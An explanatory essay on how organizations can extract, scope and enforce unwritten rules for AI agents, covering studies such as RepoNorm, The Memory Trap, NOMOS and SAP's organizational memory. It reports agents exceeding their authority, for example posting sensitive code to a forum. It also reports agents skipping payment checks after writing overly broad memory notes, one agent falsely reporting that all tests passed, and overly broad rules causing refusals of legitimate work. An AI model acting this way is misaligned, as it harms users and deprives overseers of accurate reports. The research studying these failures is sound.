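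Narrowing a norm after seeing the counterexamples is risky, because almost any pattern will hold if one keeps excluding the cases that break it. Allowing only one refinement reduces this risk. In the Jinja example, the narrower norm also makes sense because an empty list has no item to select but does have a sum.

Candidates from both channels then go through a final check. If the current code doesn't settle a specific question, RepoNorm can search the project's Git history. For the Jinja norm, it could check whether developers preserved the behaviour when they moved the asynchronous versions of the filters, which can wait for data to arrive, into the same file as the ordinary ones. One past change shows that they preserved it for the "first" filter. Such evidence can support a norm or raise doubts about it, but RepoNorm never accepts or rejects a norm on that basis alone. The final check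 can also revise a candidate's wording or limits once before accepting it, rejecting it or marking it for review.

Each accepted norm is labeled "required", "recommended" or "observed". The Jinja norm is only "observed", because the only evidence for it is what the code does. This label is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about whether a practice is a norm or a habit, because an agent learns that the convention exists without being told that the maintainers would object to a departure from it. A company could label "tell finance before a restart" as "observed" until someone confirms that it is a rule.

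### What agents gained from RepoNorm

He et al. tested RepoNorm on 121 programming tasks from six fairly small Python projects. They compiled a reference list of 160 norms relevant to the tasks and wrote automatic checks for them. Three inexpensive models attempted each task once without guidance and once with RepoNorm's accepted norms. Contribution norms concern the work that accompanies a change, such as adding tests, updating the documentation and changelog, and following the project's style.

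| Measure | Model | Without guidance | With RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with contribution norms | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% | 49.2% |
| | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 43.4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 52.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.6% | 36.4% |

RepoNorm improved compliance with contribution norms by 31.64% to 45.44% in relative terms, but the functional gains were not statistically significant. With RepoNorm, the three models passed all the functional tests and norm checks on only 10, 6 and 2 of the 121 tasks, compared with 4, 3 and 1 without it.

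The models also received general documentation of each project, generated by a system called CodeWiki. Their compliance with contribution norms changed only slightly, and Qwen's fell. So the benefit of RepoNorm probably didn't come just from giving the models more text about the project.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from inferring unwritten norms. He and colleagues didn't test the two channels separately, nor did they test the system without the search for counterexamples or the Git history. Many contribution norms are written down. In one task, Qwen's solution without guidance passed all 171 functional checks but lacked a changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires. The norm about empty lists concerns how the code behaves, and compliance with norms of that kind barely changed. It rose from 87.6% to 90.3% for one model and fell slightly for the other two, which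 had little room to improve because they already complied about 95% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a collection of checked norms helps agents, but it is only weak evidence that the inferred norms do.

In RepoNorm, GPT-6 Astra judged 258 of 300 sampled norms correct in every field, a precision of 86%. Two people independently checked a smaller sample drawn from this and another version of the norms. The two agreed on 126 of 140 norms, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with them on 114 of those 126. Because one wrong field made a whole norm count as incorrect, some of the norms marked incorrect may still have contained useful guidance.

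Recall was much lower. The accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms, or 21.88%, and at least partly covered 63. This was partly because the checking was strict. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the candidates that RepoNorm had held back and accepted some, full coverage rose to 84 norms, but precision fell to 75.17%. The reference list may also be incomplete, because the researchers wrote it themselves with help from language models.

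Preparing the norms took about nine minutes for each version of a project. The agents then used about a third more tokens (the units of text that models process) than they did without guidance, probably because they had more to read and more to do. So far the system analyses only Python code, and its performance on large projects is unknown.

### Comparing an attempt with the real change

A repository contains thousands of regularities, most of which an experienced programmer would follow anyway. *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) focuses on the conventions that an agent gets wrong. The agent receives a description of a past change and the code as it was before the change, and tries to make the change. It then compares its attempt with what the developers did and updates a document of lessons. It repeats this with later changes, adding, revising or withdrawing lessons as needed, and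 consults the document when it works on new tasks.

In the likelihood ratio, the agent's own attempt serves as the "no norm" prediction. If the agent follows a convention without being told, its attempt doesn't differ from the operators' actions on that point, so there is no lesson to extract. An agent that tried to handle the payments company's past tickets would probably log in and restart the primary, just as the operators did. The main difference would be the operators' message to finance.

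The difference can also be accidental. Developers often choose one of several good solutions, and the agent may mistake their choice for a rule. The comparison also can't distinguish a norm from a default, since a message sent by a form would look like one written by an operator.

Li and colleagues tested the method on one internal repository of code for training AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 learned from 24 past changes and then attempted seven later ones, with and without the lessons. The researchers tried four ways of organising the learning, and the most successful by several measures had the agent study all 24 changes in order. With the lessons, the overlap between the files it edited and those the developers had edited rose from 61% to 80%, and its changes went from 159% longer than the real ones on average to 69% longer.

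Other results were mixed. Two language models judged the solutions in pairs. In the least successful arrangement, one preferred the solution with lessons in 26% of comparisons and the other in 46%. In one of the better arrangements, the lessons helped the agent reproduce the developers' logic and avoid unnecessary code, but not match the project's style. The judges preferred the style of the solution with lessons in 27% of comparisons and the style of the one without in 38%. In one task, the lessons led the agent to keep a redundant safety check. The test used only seven tasks from a single repository, so one unusual task can change these averages considerably.

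### Corrections in code review

In code reviews, colleagues comment on a proposed change before it becomes part of the project. Their comments include objections that don't appear in the finished code, which shows only what developers eventually accepted. A comment such as "Please add a changelog entry" is a correction that plays much the same role as the scolding in the simulated park. It also names the missing action, so a program doesn't have to guess it from earlier events.

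He and colleagues cite SWE-Shield, a system that uses this evidence by extracting design constraints from reviews and having a language model check whether new changes respect them. A review comment isn't always a norm, since reviewers also express personal preferences and sometimes withdraw an objection after discussion. A correction is better evidence of a norm if the programmer made the requested change, and better still if several reviewers asked different people for the same change. The payments company could look for similar exchanges in the comments on its restart tickets, especially the ticket without a message to finance.

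## Deciding how far a rule applies

Suppose the payments company finds the comment "We shouldn't have done this" on the ticket for the 2024 restart. The comment is evidence that someone broke a rule, but it doesn't show which other restarts the rule forbids. An extractor that concludes the rule forbids all restarts has overgeneralized, meaning it has given the rule a wider scope than the evidence supports. This can happen even when the extractor reads the comment correctly, because both narrow and broad rules fit the same evidence.

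### Eight rules that fit one restart

The 2024 restart had three features that a rule could use as conditions: it involved the payments database, it happened during month-end close, and the replica was lagging. A rule can include or omit each condition, so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules, all of which forbid that restart.

| Candidate rule | Evidence that it is too wide |
|---|---|
| Do not restart this database during month-end close while the replica lags | Staff accepted another restart in the same circumstances |
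| Do not restart this database while the replica lags | Staff accepted a restart on an ordinary day despite a lag |
| Do not restart this database during month-end close | Staff accepted a restart during close when the replica was up to date |
| Do not restart any database during month-end close while its replica lags | Staff accepted such a restart of a different database |
| Do not restart any database while its replica lags | Staff accepted a restart of a different database on an ordinary day despite a lag |
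| Do not restart any database during month-end close | Staff accepted a restart of a different database during close |
| Never restart this database | The runbook tells operators to restart it |
| Never restart a database | The same line of the runbook |

The rules are only roughly ordered from narrow to wide, because a ban during close and a ban during a lag overlap but neither contains the other. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called the set of rules that still fit the evidence a version space, and described learning as shrinking it. Each accepted restart removes every rule that would have forbidden it. For example, if staff accept a restart of the payments database during close when the replica is up to date, four of the eight rules are removed, and the remaining four all include the lag as a condition.

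Accepted restarts can show that a rule is too wide, but only another objection can show that it is too narrow. If a manager also complained about a restart on an ordinary day while the replica was lagging, a rule limited to month-end close would be too narrow because it wouldn't cover that complaint. RepoNorm's search for counterexamples relies on similar reasoning, but a repository has many functions to check, while this company has only 15 restarts.

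Asking is usually quicker. An engineer who objected to the 2024 restart can say whether the objection would still hold on an ordinary day, with an up-to-date replica, or for another database. If the company has a single rule built from these three features, the three answers identify it. But the company may have two rules, one protecting payments and the other finance's work, or the list may omit the relevant feature. Each added feature doubles the number of candidate rules.

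Tests can supply some of the same evidence. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets agents revise their understanding of a company policy after corrective feedback in tests before deployment. Where the policy's wording differed from what the organization required, existing memory methods almost never succeeded, because they treated the wording as correct. PolicyBank closed up to 82% of the gap to a human oracle.

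### How widely models write and read rules

Without such evidence, language models tend to choose a broad rule. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model then wrote a note for future sessions. A typical note was an instruction not to ask for confirmation before taking actions, with no mention of the chore. On a five-level scale of scope, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

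The notes changed what the agents did later. When given a note in simulated high-stakes tasks, such as sending a large payment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check in 66% to 81% of episodes, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without memory, both skipped it in less than 1%. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this failure, so the percentages don't predict how often it happens in ordinary work.

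Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a rule's scope can grow. A note can cover situations in which the original history doesn't justify the action, or an agent can infer a wider rule than the note states and act on it. To separate the two, the researchers gave some agents the raw transcript of the chore, which can't be broader than the conversation it records. The same two models still skipped checks in 10% to 60% of episodes. Careful extraction therefore can't prevent all overgeneralization. Ratings of the notes' scope also didn't consistently predict unsafe actions, so a reviewer who reads only the notes will miss part of the problem.

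These notes widened a permission, and the agents did too much. Widening a prohibition makes agents do too little, which may be one source of the over-refusal that Dai and Wang observed with AgentGuard. Choosing the wider rule when in doubt is therefore reckless for permissions, although it is cautious for prohibitions.

One partial remedy is to require each rule to include its limits. The system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) stores each learned rule with separate conditions for when to use it and when to avoid it, and its extractor may return no rule.

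### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have long argued about how far rules apply, most famously over an invented ban on vehicles in a public park. H. L. A. Hart used it in 1958 to argue that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied with a case that seemed to belong to the core, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the ban covers it without asking what the ban is for.

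Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers another of Fuller's examples, because it is debatable whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. In it, a station forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is certainly asleep and so breaks the rule as worded, though enforcing it here would not serve its purpose.

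*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) treats such conflicts as normal. A rule is a generalization that serves some purpose, and it will usually cover some cases that the purpose doesn't require (over-inclusion) and miss some that it does (under-inclusion). A minimum driving age of 16 excludes some responsible 15-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Likewise, if the purpose of "do not restart the primary during month-end close" is to avoid losing payments, the rule forbids safe restarts during the close when the replica is up to date, and allows unsafe ones at other times when the replica lags. If the purpose is to let finance work undisturbed, the lag is irrelevant and the rule may fit its purpose well. An extractor therefore can't determine whether a rule is too broad without identifying its purpose, and the postmortem supports both purposes.

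Even when a rule's purpose is recorded, someone must still decide whether an agent may act on it. Someone who decides case by case treats a rule as a rule of thumb and drops it when it doesn't serve its purpose, while someone who follows rules in Schauer's sense treats the wording as a reason to comply even when the result is poor. Schauer argues that we sometimes have to accept a bad result to keep judges or police officers from rewriting a rule to suit their own, possibly mistaken, idea of the best outcome. That argument applies strongly to an agent that can act thousands of times before anyone checks its interpretation of a rule's purpose.

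Schauer also observes that someone who narrows a ban seems to claim less authority than someone who widens it. A restaurant official who admits a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to overstep less than one who uses the sign to turn away bears and pigs. But an agent, like the customer with the dog, gains freedom when a ban on it is narrowed. The company therefore has more reason to require approval when the agent narrows a ban than when it widens one.

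### Do language models follow the wording or the purpose?

Most people use both a rule's text and its purpose to decide how far it applies. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida) reports experiments in which text influenced people's judgments more than purpose did, although purpose mattered more when people answered spontaneously.

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports similar tests on 13 models. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs so that unruly pets won't disturb customers. A blind customer's well-trained guide dog violates the wording but not the purpose, while an unruly pet monkey violates the purpose but not the wording. Both wording and purpose affected every model's judgments, including in new scenarios written after the training cutoffs of the models tested on them, but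 the balance differed between models. When told to reflect before answering, Claude 3 Opus judged that the rule had been broken in 98% of cases that violated only the wording and 24% of those that violated only the purpose. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 70% and 49%. Among newer models, including GPT-5.5, more reasoning usually made no detectable difference.

Models look much more rigid when they have to decide what to do. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and 13 models six scenarios, each with ten degrees of departure from a policy. In one, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Most people (72.7%) would process the return, but the models usually refused. In another, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01.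 Most people (92.3%) would buy it. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree, and less often than Gemini models, the most flexible group, in 48.

People were also less willing to approve larger departures from the rule. About 60% would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but only 9% would approve one 15 miles outside it. The models' answers barely changed with distance. Prompting them to reason within an ethical framework didn't help much, but fine-tuning OpenAI models on 50 human explanations made their decisions more like people's, even in unrelated scenarios.

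The two studies may be compatible. Nunes and colleagues stated each rule's purpose and asked whether someone had broken the rule, whereas the shirt policy came without a reason and the model had to grant or refuse an exception. Stating the purpose may make models more flexible, but neither study tested this directly. The yes-or-no format may also have contributed. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), even leading models sometimes interpret legal language implausibly when they have to give a binary answer. A real agent could ask the friend about the extra cent. DiSorbo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

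A company can at least make interpretation more consistent. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two methods from law: rewriting ambiguous rules, and telling models how to interpret them. Both methods made a panel of models agree more often across 5,000 realistic scenarios. However, a panel can still agree on a reading that is too broad.

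### Exceptions as default rules

In formal logic, one way to represent exceptions is with default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. Raymond Reiter published an influential logic of this kind in 1980. The strict reading of the payments company's sentence about telling finance, with its exception for nights and its return to the duty during month-end close, needs two defaults:

must tell finance ← restart planned, and no exemption shown

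exempt ← night, and month-end close not shown

The conclusion changes as facts arrive:

1. An operator plans a restart. Nothing shows an exemption, so the operator must tell finance.
2. It is night. Nothing shows that close is under way, so the operator is exempt. The exemption defeats the first rule, and the duty disappears.
3. Close is under way. This defeats the exemption, and the duty returns.

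Default rules let a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion, which ordinary deductive logic does not allow. They suit norms because people learn a rule first and its exceptions later.

The words "not shown" can cause errors because they treat a missing fact as a false one. If the agent can't read finance's calendar, it can't show that close is under way, so it will conclude that it is exempt even on the busiest night of the month. A safer second rule would grant the exemption only if the agent can show that close is *not* under way. The two versions differ only when the agent doesn't know whether close is under way, so the extractor has to decide what the agent should do in that case, usually without guidance from the source text.

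*ToolGuardian* (2026) uses executable logic rules to decide which tools an agent may use. Writing a rule in logic makes its scope exact, but the paper warns that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still produce a wrong decision.

Defaults also clarify a disagreement about exceptions. Hart thought that legal rules always remain open to exceptions nobody can list in advance. *Three Concepts of Rules* (Moore, 1991) describes Schauer's view that adding an exception to a rule makes it a different rule, and that a rule is no longer a rule if people can add exceptions as they apply it. A company can accept that it cannot foresee every exception and still give its agent a closed list. The agent applies the listed exceptions, and if another case seems to deserve one, it asks someone with the authority to change the rule.

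### SAP's organizational memory

A study from the software company SAP shows what one badly scoped rule can do. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, propose a shared store of rules for all of a company's agents. Each entry has a name, a link to its source, tags for finding it, and three parts that describe the rule:

- **Applicability:** all purchase requisitions (internal requests to buy something), in every part of the company.
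- **Action:** assign a valid cost center, the unit that will bear the cost, and reject the requisition if the requester doesn't provide one.
- **Purpose:** make every expense traceable to a responsible unit.

A program extracts the entries from documents and compares them with those already in the store. It checks that each has a clear scope and contains only one rule, and it looks for duplicates and conflicts. In the full design, a human expert then approves, edits or rejects the changes.

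For the test, the researchers wrote nine documents for an imaginary company. Five concerned purchasing and contained 11 rules, while the other four were distractors from departments such as human resources. An agent received ten requests from employees and had to create a requisition for each one or refuse it. A requisition counted as correct only if the material, quantity and vendor were right. The researchers ran each request four times with each of two models.

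| What the agent could consult | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| The five document passages most similar to the request | 70% | 80% |
| Extracted rules selected for the task | 88% | 95% |

Without documents, the agents often created requisitions that broke the rules. Searching for similar passages helped, but it missed rules that apply to everything. When an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost center, the agent created the requisition, because the finance policy requiring a cost center didn't resemble a request for notebooks. The extracted rules mostly solved this problem.

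Most of the remaining errors were refusals of legitimate requests, which Kirchdorfer and colleagues traced to a single extracted rule that applied too broadly. The cost-center rule, however, was useful because it covered every requisition, so an extractor has to find out which rules are universal instead of giving every rule a narrow scope.

The test was small. Each model made 40 attempts, four at each of ten requests, so 88% means about five errors and 95% means two. The advantage over passage search was six or seven attempts per model, and repeated runs of the same request aren't independent evidence. The researchers didn't test an agent that could read all nine documents. They argued that this wouldn't scale to a real company, but it would have been a natural comparison here. They also didn't compare the rules with and without the purpose field, so the field's contribution is unknown.

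### What a wide rule costs

A rule that is slightly too wide can block far more legitimate work than misconduct, simply because there is more legitimate work. Suppose that a company's agents attempt 5,000 legitimate actions and 5 violations a day. A rule wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate actions and catches 90% of the violations:

false blocks = 0.02 × 5,000 = 100

correct blocks = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

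share of blocks that are correct = 4.5 / 104.5 ≈ 4.3%

If a rule decides correctly about 98% of the time, about 96% of its blocks are therefore wrong. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only 0.09% of legitimate actions.

This may still be a good rule. If each false block takes someone ten minutes to resolve, the company loses almost 17 hours of work a day. The rule saves time overall if each violation it stops would have wasted more than 100 × 10 / 4.5 ≈ 222 minutes, or just under four hours. The PocketOS deletion, which caused an outage of more than 30 hours, easily passes this test, but a missing changelog entry doesn't.

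The calculation assumes that people examine each block properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer in the example would also approve about 96% of the blocked actions. But someone who has approved 25 harmless actions in a row is poorly prepared to notice when the next one is harmful.

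Narrowing the rule can greatly increase the share of its blocks that are correct. If all five violations involve the production database, and only 200 of the legitimate actions do, a rule limited to that database with the same error rates makes 4 false blocks and 4.5 correct ones, so more than half of its blocks are correct. However, the narrower rule would miss any violation outside that database.

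If a single missed violation could ruin the company, the number of misses matters much more than the share of blocks that are correct. The wide rule in the example misses one violation every two days, so it would be inadequate in that case even if it never blocked legitimate work. The company would need a still wider rule or a way to make the damage reversible. A wide rule does little harm when there is rarely a legitimate reason to do what it forbids. For example, "Never delete the only backup" would block almost nothing that anyone needs, so the company can adopt it without working out its exact limits.

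The rule "Never restart a database" is different because a restart is sometimes the repair. If the agent refuses to restart the primary while queries are hanging, customers may be unable to pay until someone wakes up to intervene. For the payments company, wrongly blocking a restart can cost as much as the six minutes of payments the company lost in 2024.

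## Turning rules into instructions and enforced checks

Once the payments company knows its restart rules and how far they apply, it has to get them to the agent. It can put them in an instruction file, build checks that test each action before it happens, or do both. Instructions can cover any rule that people can put into words, but checks work only for rules that a program can test. Checks also enforce a misread rule as strictly as a correct one.

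### How well agents follow instruction files

Most of the text in instruction files describes the project rather than restricting the agent. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 25,532 statements from 679 files on GitHub. About 65% were facts about the project, such as where to find an API key, and only 3% were safety rules such as "do not modify unrelated files". According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the rules in instruction files mostly concern code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow. Some are precise enough for a program to check. For example, 36.7% of the files with rules about commit messages require one particular format.

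Agents follow simple instructions well. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files, and 300 tasks from popular projects without such files. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when an instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. Projects that mention uv are probably the ones that need it, which may explain part of the difference.

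Following the files didn't make the agents much better at their tasks. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and files written by a language model lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The model-written files also increased costs by 20% to 23%, because the agents ran more tests and read more code. Task success is the wrong measure for a rule like "tell finance", though, because a restart works equally well whether or not finance knows about it.

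Agents' compliance depends on what a rule requires. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects that have rules for AI contributors. Some rules add a step, such as disclosing that an AI wrote the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the disclosure rule in 37% of runs. Other rules require the agent to refuse the task or hand it to a person, and no agent ever did either.

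One reason is that the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But when the researchers quoted the relevant rule, Sonnet's disclosure rate rose to 77%, while refusals stayed at zero for three agents and reached only 10% for GPT-5.5. An agent at the payments company might therefore follow "tell finance first" fairly often, because it can still finish the job. An instruction may not be enough for "Do not restart during month-end close", because following that rule means leaving the job undone.

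Agents follow instructions less reliably as tasks get longer. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites experiments by McMillan in which compliance declined as interactions went on. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two systems in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. The first system enforced its limits in code, while the second only stated them in the prompt. In the second system, agents often exceeded a limit of 30 iterations, and one reached 67.

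### Limits that an instruction leaves unstated

People seldom list everything an agent may not do, so the agent has to infer some limits from the request. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed these limits. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their authority and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the instruction doesn't authorize.

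In one task, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a compilation error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code. The researchers left such actions unblocked in the test environment to see what agents would do without access controls.

The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools). The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations, but it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents also overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm as when it wouldn't.

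The tasks include pressures that tempt an agent to overstep, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday work. It could also be too low for these tasks, because the researchers counted only the actions on their lists. Still, it suggests that capable agents often fail to infer a limit that most people would consider obvious.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. It doesn't prove that asking helps, because agents chose when to ask and may have asked in runs that would have gone well anyway.

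### Whether to write "do" or "do not"

The title *Guardrails Beat Guidance* is also advice on how to word rules, but little evidence supports it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first tested whether rules help at all. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 programming tasks that it had solved in some earlier attempts and failed in others. It solved 50.0% without rules and more with each of seven kinds of rule file, up to 63.8%. Randomly chosen files did as well as carefully selected ones, and even files for the wrong programming language seemed to help. The researchers suggest that having rules makes the agent work more carefully, regardless of their content.

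None of the seven improvements was statistically significant individually. The researchers rely on all seven comparisons showing an improvement, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But all seven used the same run without rules as their baseline, so an unusually low score in that run, by chance, could explain all the improvements. In the second experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of the same 58 tasks without rules, more than it solved with some of the rule files in the first.

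They then removed rules one at a time from a set of 18, using 35 tasks. Removing any of three rules, all prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code", lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points. Removing any of four others, all telling the agent to do something, such as follow the project's code style, raised it by more than five points. The remaining 11 made little difference. The pattern disappears if only changes of more than ten points count. It also concerns only task success, and a project's maintainers may want their code style followed even if this makes the agent slightly worse at fixing bugs.

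*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) measured compliance instead and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Models followed more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual coding style, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it. "Use X" seemed easier to follow than "do not use Y", perhaps because a prohibition leaves the model to find an alternative. The two findings are compatible, since a prohibition can be harder to follow and still do more good when the agent follows it.

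A rule can also combine both forms, as in AgentGuard, which pairs each prohibition with an alternative. Dai and Wang specify that the alternative, written in the Instead field, should be the smallest change that avoids the bad outcome and still achieves the user's goal.

Even sensible rules can make an agent perform worse. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on small repositories, with and without a rules file. One rule told them to add idempotency keys, which prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice. This conflicted with another rule, to do exactly what the task asked, because the tasks didn't ask for such keys. Three agents followed the task and performed almost as well as they had without the file. The fourth, Codex CLI, passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that all tests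 passed when it had failed more than half of the hidden ones. The agents produced none of the bugs the study looked for, with or without the file, so the study couldn't show whether the file helps prevent them.

### How NOMOS turns a policy into checks

An enforced check needs a rule that a program can evaluate. Engineers can write such rules by hand, but this takes time for a long policy, and the rules need maintenance. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that converts a written policy into a gate, which is code that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and allows or blocks it. The paper tests the compiler on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy.

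Some of the preparation is manual. For each kind of business, a person defines the conditions that the gate can test, such as "the user has confirmed" or "the cabin is basic economy". The airline, retail and telecom policies have 34 of these conditions in total. The person also records which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments it needs. An argument is a value that the agent passes to a tool, such as a reservation number.

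The compiler then works in four steps:

1. **Split the policy.** A program divides the text into clauses and notes the section each one comes from.
2. **Extract candidates.** A language model reads each clause and proposes rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds", using only the prepared conditions. It does this five times because its answers vary.
3. **Verify and vote.** A program compares each candidate with the tool definitions, which list the tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects those that can't work. It then merges duplicates and drops any rule that only a minority of the five readings produced.
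4. **Emit the rules.** The program writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second step uses a language model. The gate decides in microseconds without one. The compiler produced 10 rules from 79 airline candidates and 5 from 53 retail candidates.

### What happens when a fact is missing

Each NOMOS rule is either a prohibition or a precondition. A prohibition blocks a call *while* its condition holds, whereas a precondition blocks a call *until* its condition holds:

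prohibition: block if the condition is known to be true

precondition: block unless the condition is known to be true

The payments company could write its rule about month-end close in either form.

| What finance's calendar shows | Prohibition: block while close is under way | Precondition: block until the calendar shows no close |
|---|---|---|
| Close is under way | Blocks the restart | Blocks the restart |
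| No close is under way | Allows the restart | Allows the restart |
| Nothing, because the calendar is down | Allows the restart | Blocks the restart |

When the calendar is down, there is no evidence either way about whether a close is under way. The prohibition lets the call through because it blocks only on evidence of a close, while the precondition blocks the call because it requires evidence that the close is over. As with default rules, the compiler has to choose between the two even if the policy's author never thought about it. NOMOS prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

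That is a sensible choice for a booking that can wait, but less clearly right for a restart. If the calendar and the database fail on the same night, the precondition prolongs the outage, while the prohibition may let the agent interrupt finance's work.

The gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. It ignores the agent's statement that it has told finance, but would accept a messaging tool's record of the message. Each confirmation also covers only one attempt, even if that attempt fails. In one conversation, a customer agreed to a booking, the booking call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the customer hadn't confirmed it, and the agent transferred the customer to a person.

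### Misreadings that a gate would enforce

Many of the language model's candidates could not have worked. Yu and colleagues' program compared candidates with the tool definitions, and the researchers counted the defects it found.

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
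| The condition needs an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the program can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation by looking them up by email, or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so the agent could never have helped anyone. The program detected that the rule blocked the same two tools that could satisfy its condition, and it removed them from the blocked list.

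The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to the booking database. Some candidates applied this to eight tools that only look up or calculate information, so a customer would have had to approve a flight status check. The program limited the rule to tools that change data.

Both rules are overgeneralizations. A human reader would probably narrow them, knowing that a rule about authentication can't forbid authenticating, but a gate enforces rules as written. None of the candidates was rejected for naming a nonexistent tool, although people often expect language models to invent things.

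A model can misread a clause the same way each time, so voting doesn't solve the problem. Yu and colleagues extracted a new pool of candidates and switched off the checks one at a time. Without the check for rules that block their own remedy, the authentication rule passed the vote. With the vote and every check off, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not work, and five retail rules, three of which could not. A larger, more capable model made similar mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

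The checks show that a rule can work, but not that it is correct. In one case, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocked a tool for changing reservations. The same tool handles cabin upgrades, which the policy allows even for basic economy, so the rule blocked some legitimate upgrades. The researchers' handwritten reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the rule with them couldn't reveal it. The mistake was found when a language model reviewed a sample of the refusals against the full policy. The checks also examine one rule at a time, so two rules can pass separately and still block each other's remedies.

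### A billing rule that came out backwards

A rule can be well formed and still be wrong. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues compiled a telecom policy that requires agents to confirm a bill is overdue before asking the customer to pay it. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. The rule passed every static check because its condition and tool both existed and were compatible.

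The researchers caught the mistake by replaying past conversations in which an agent had completed its task without a gate, and checking which calls each rule would have blocked. The billing rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition also guarded a tool for reactivating a phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls. The replay therefore indicated that the problem was applying the condition to payment requests, and the researchers could keep it for line reactivation.

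This test needs no new test cases and no language model. A good rule should seldom block calls in conversations that went well, while an inverted one blocks nearly all of them. If the payments company replayed its 15 restarts, the rule "tell finance first" would block one, and an inverted version that blocks restarts after a message to finance would block the other 14.

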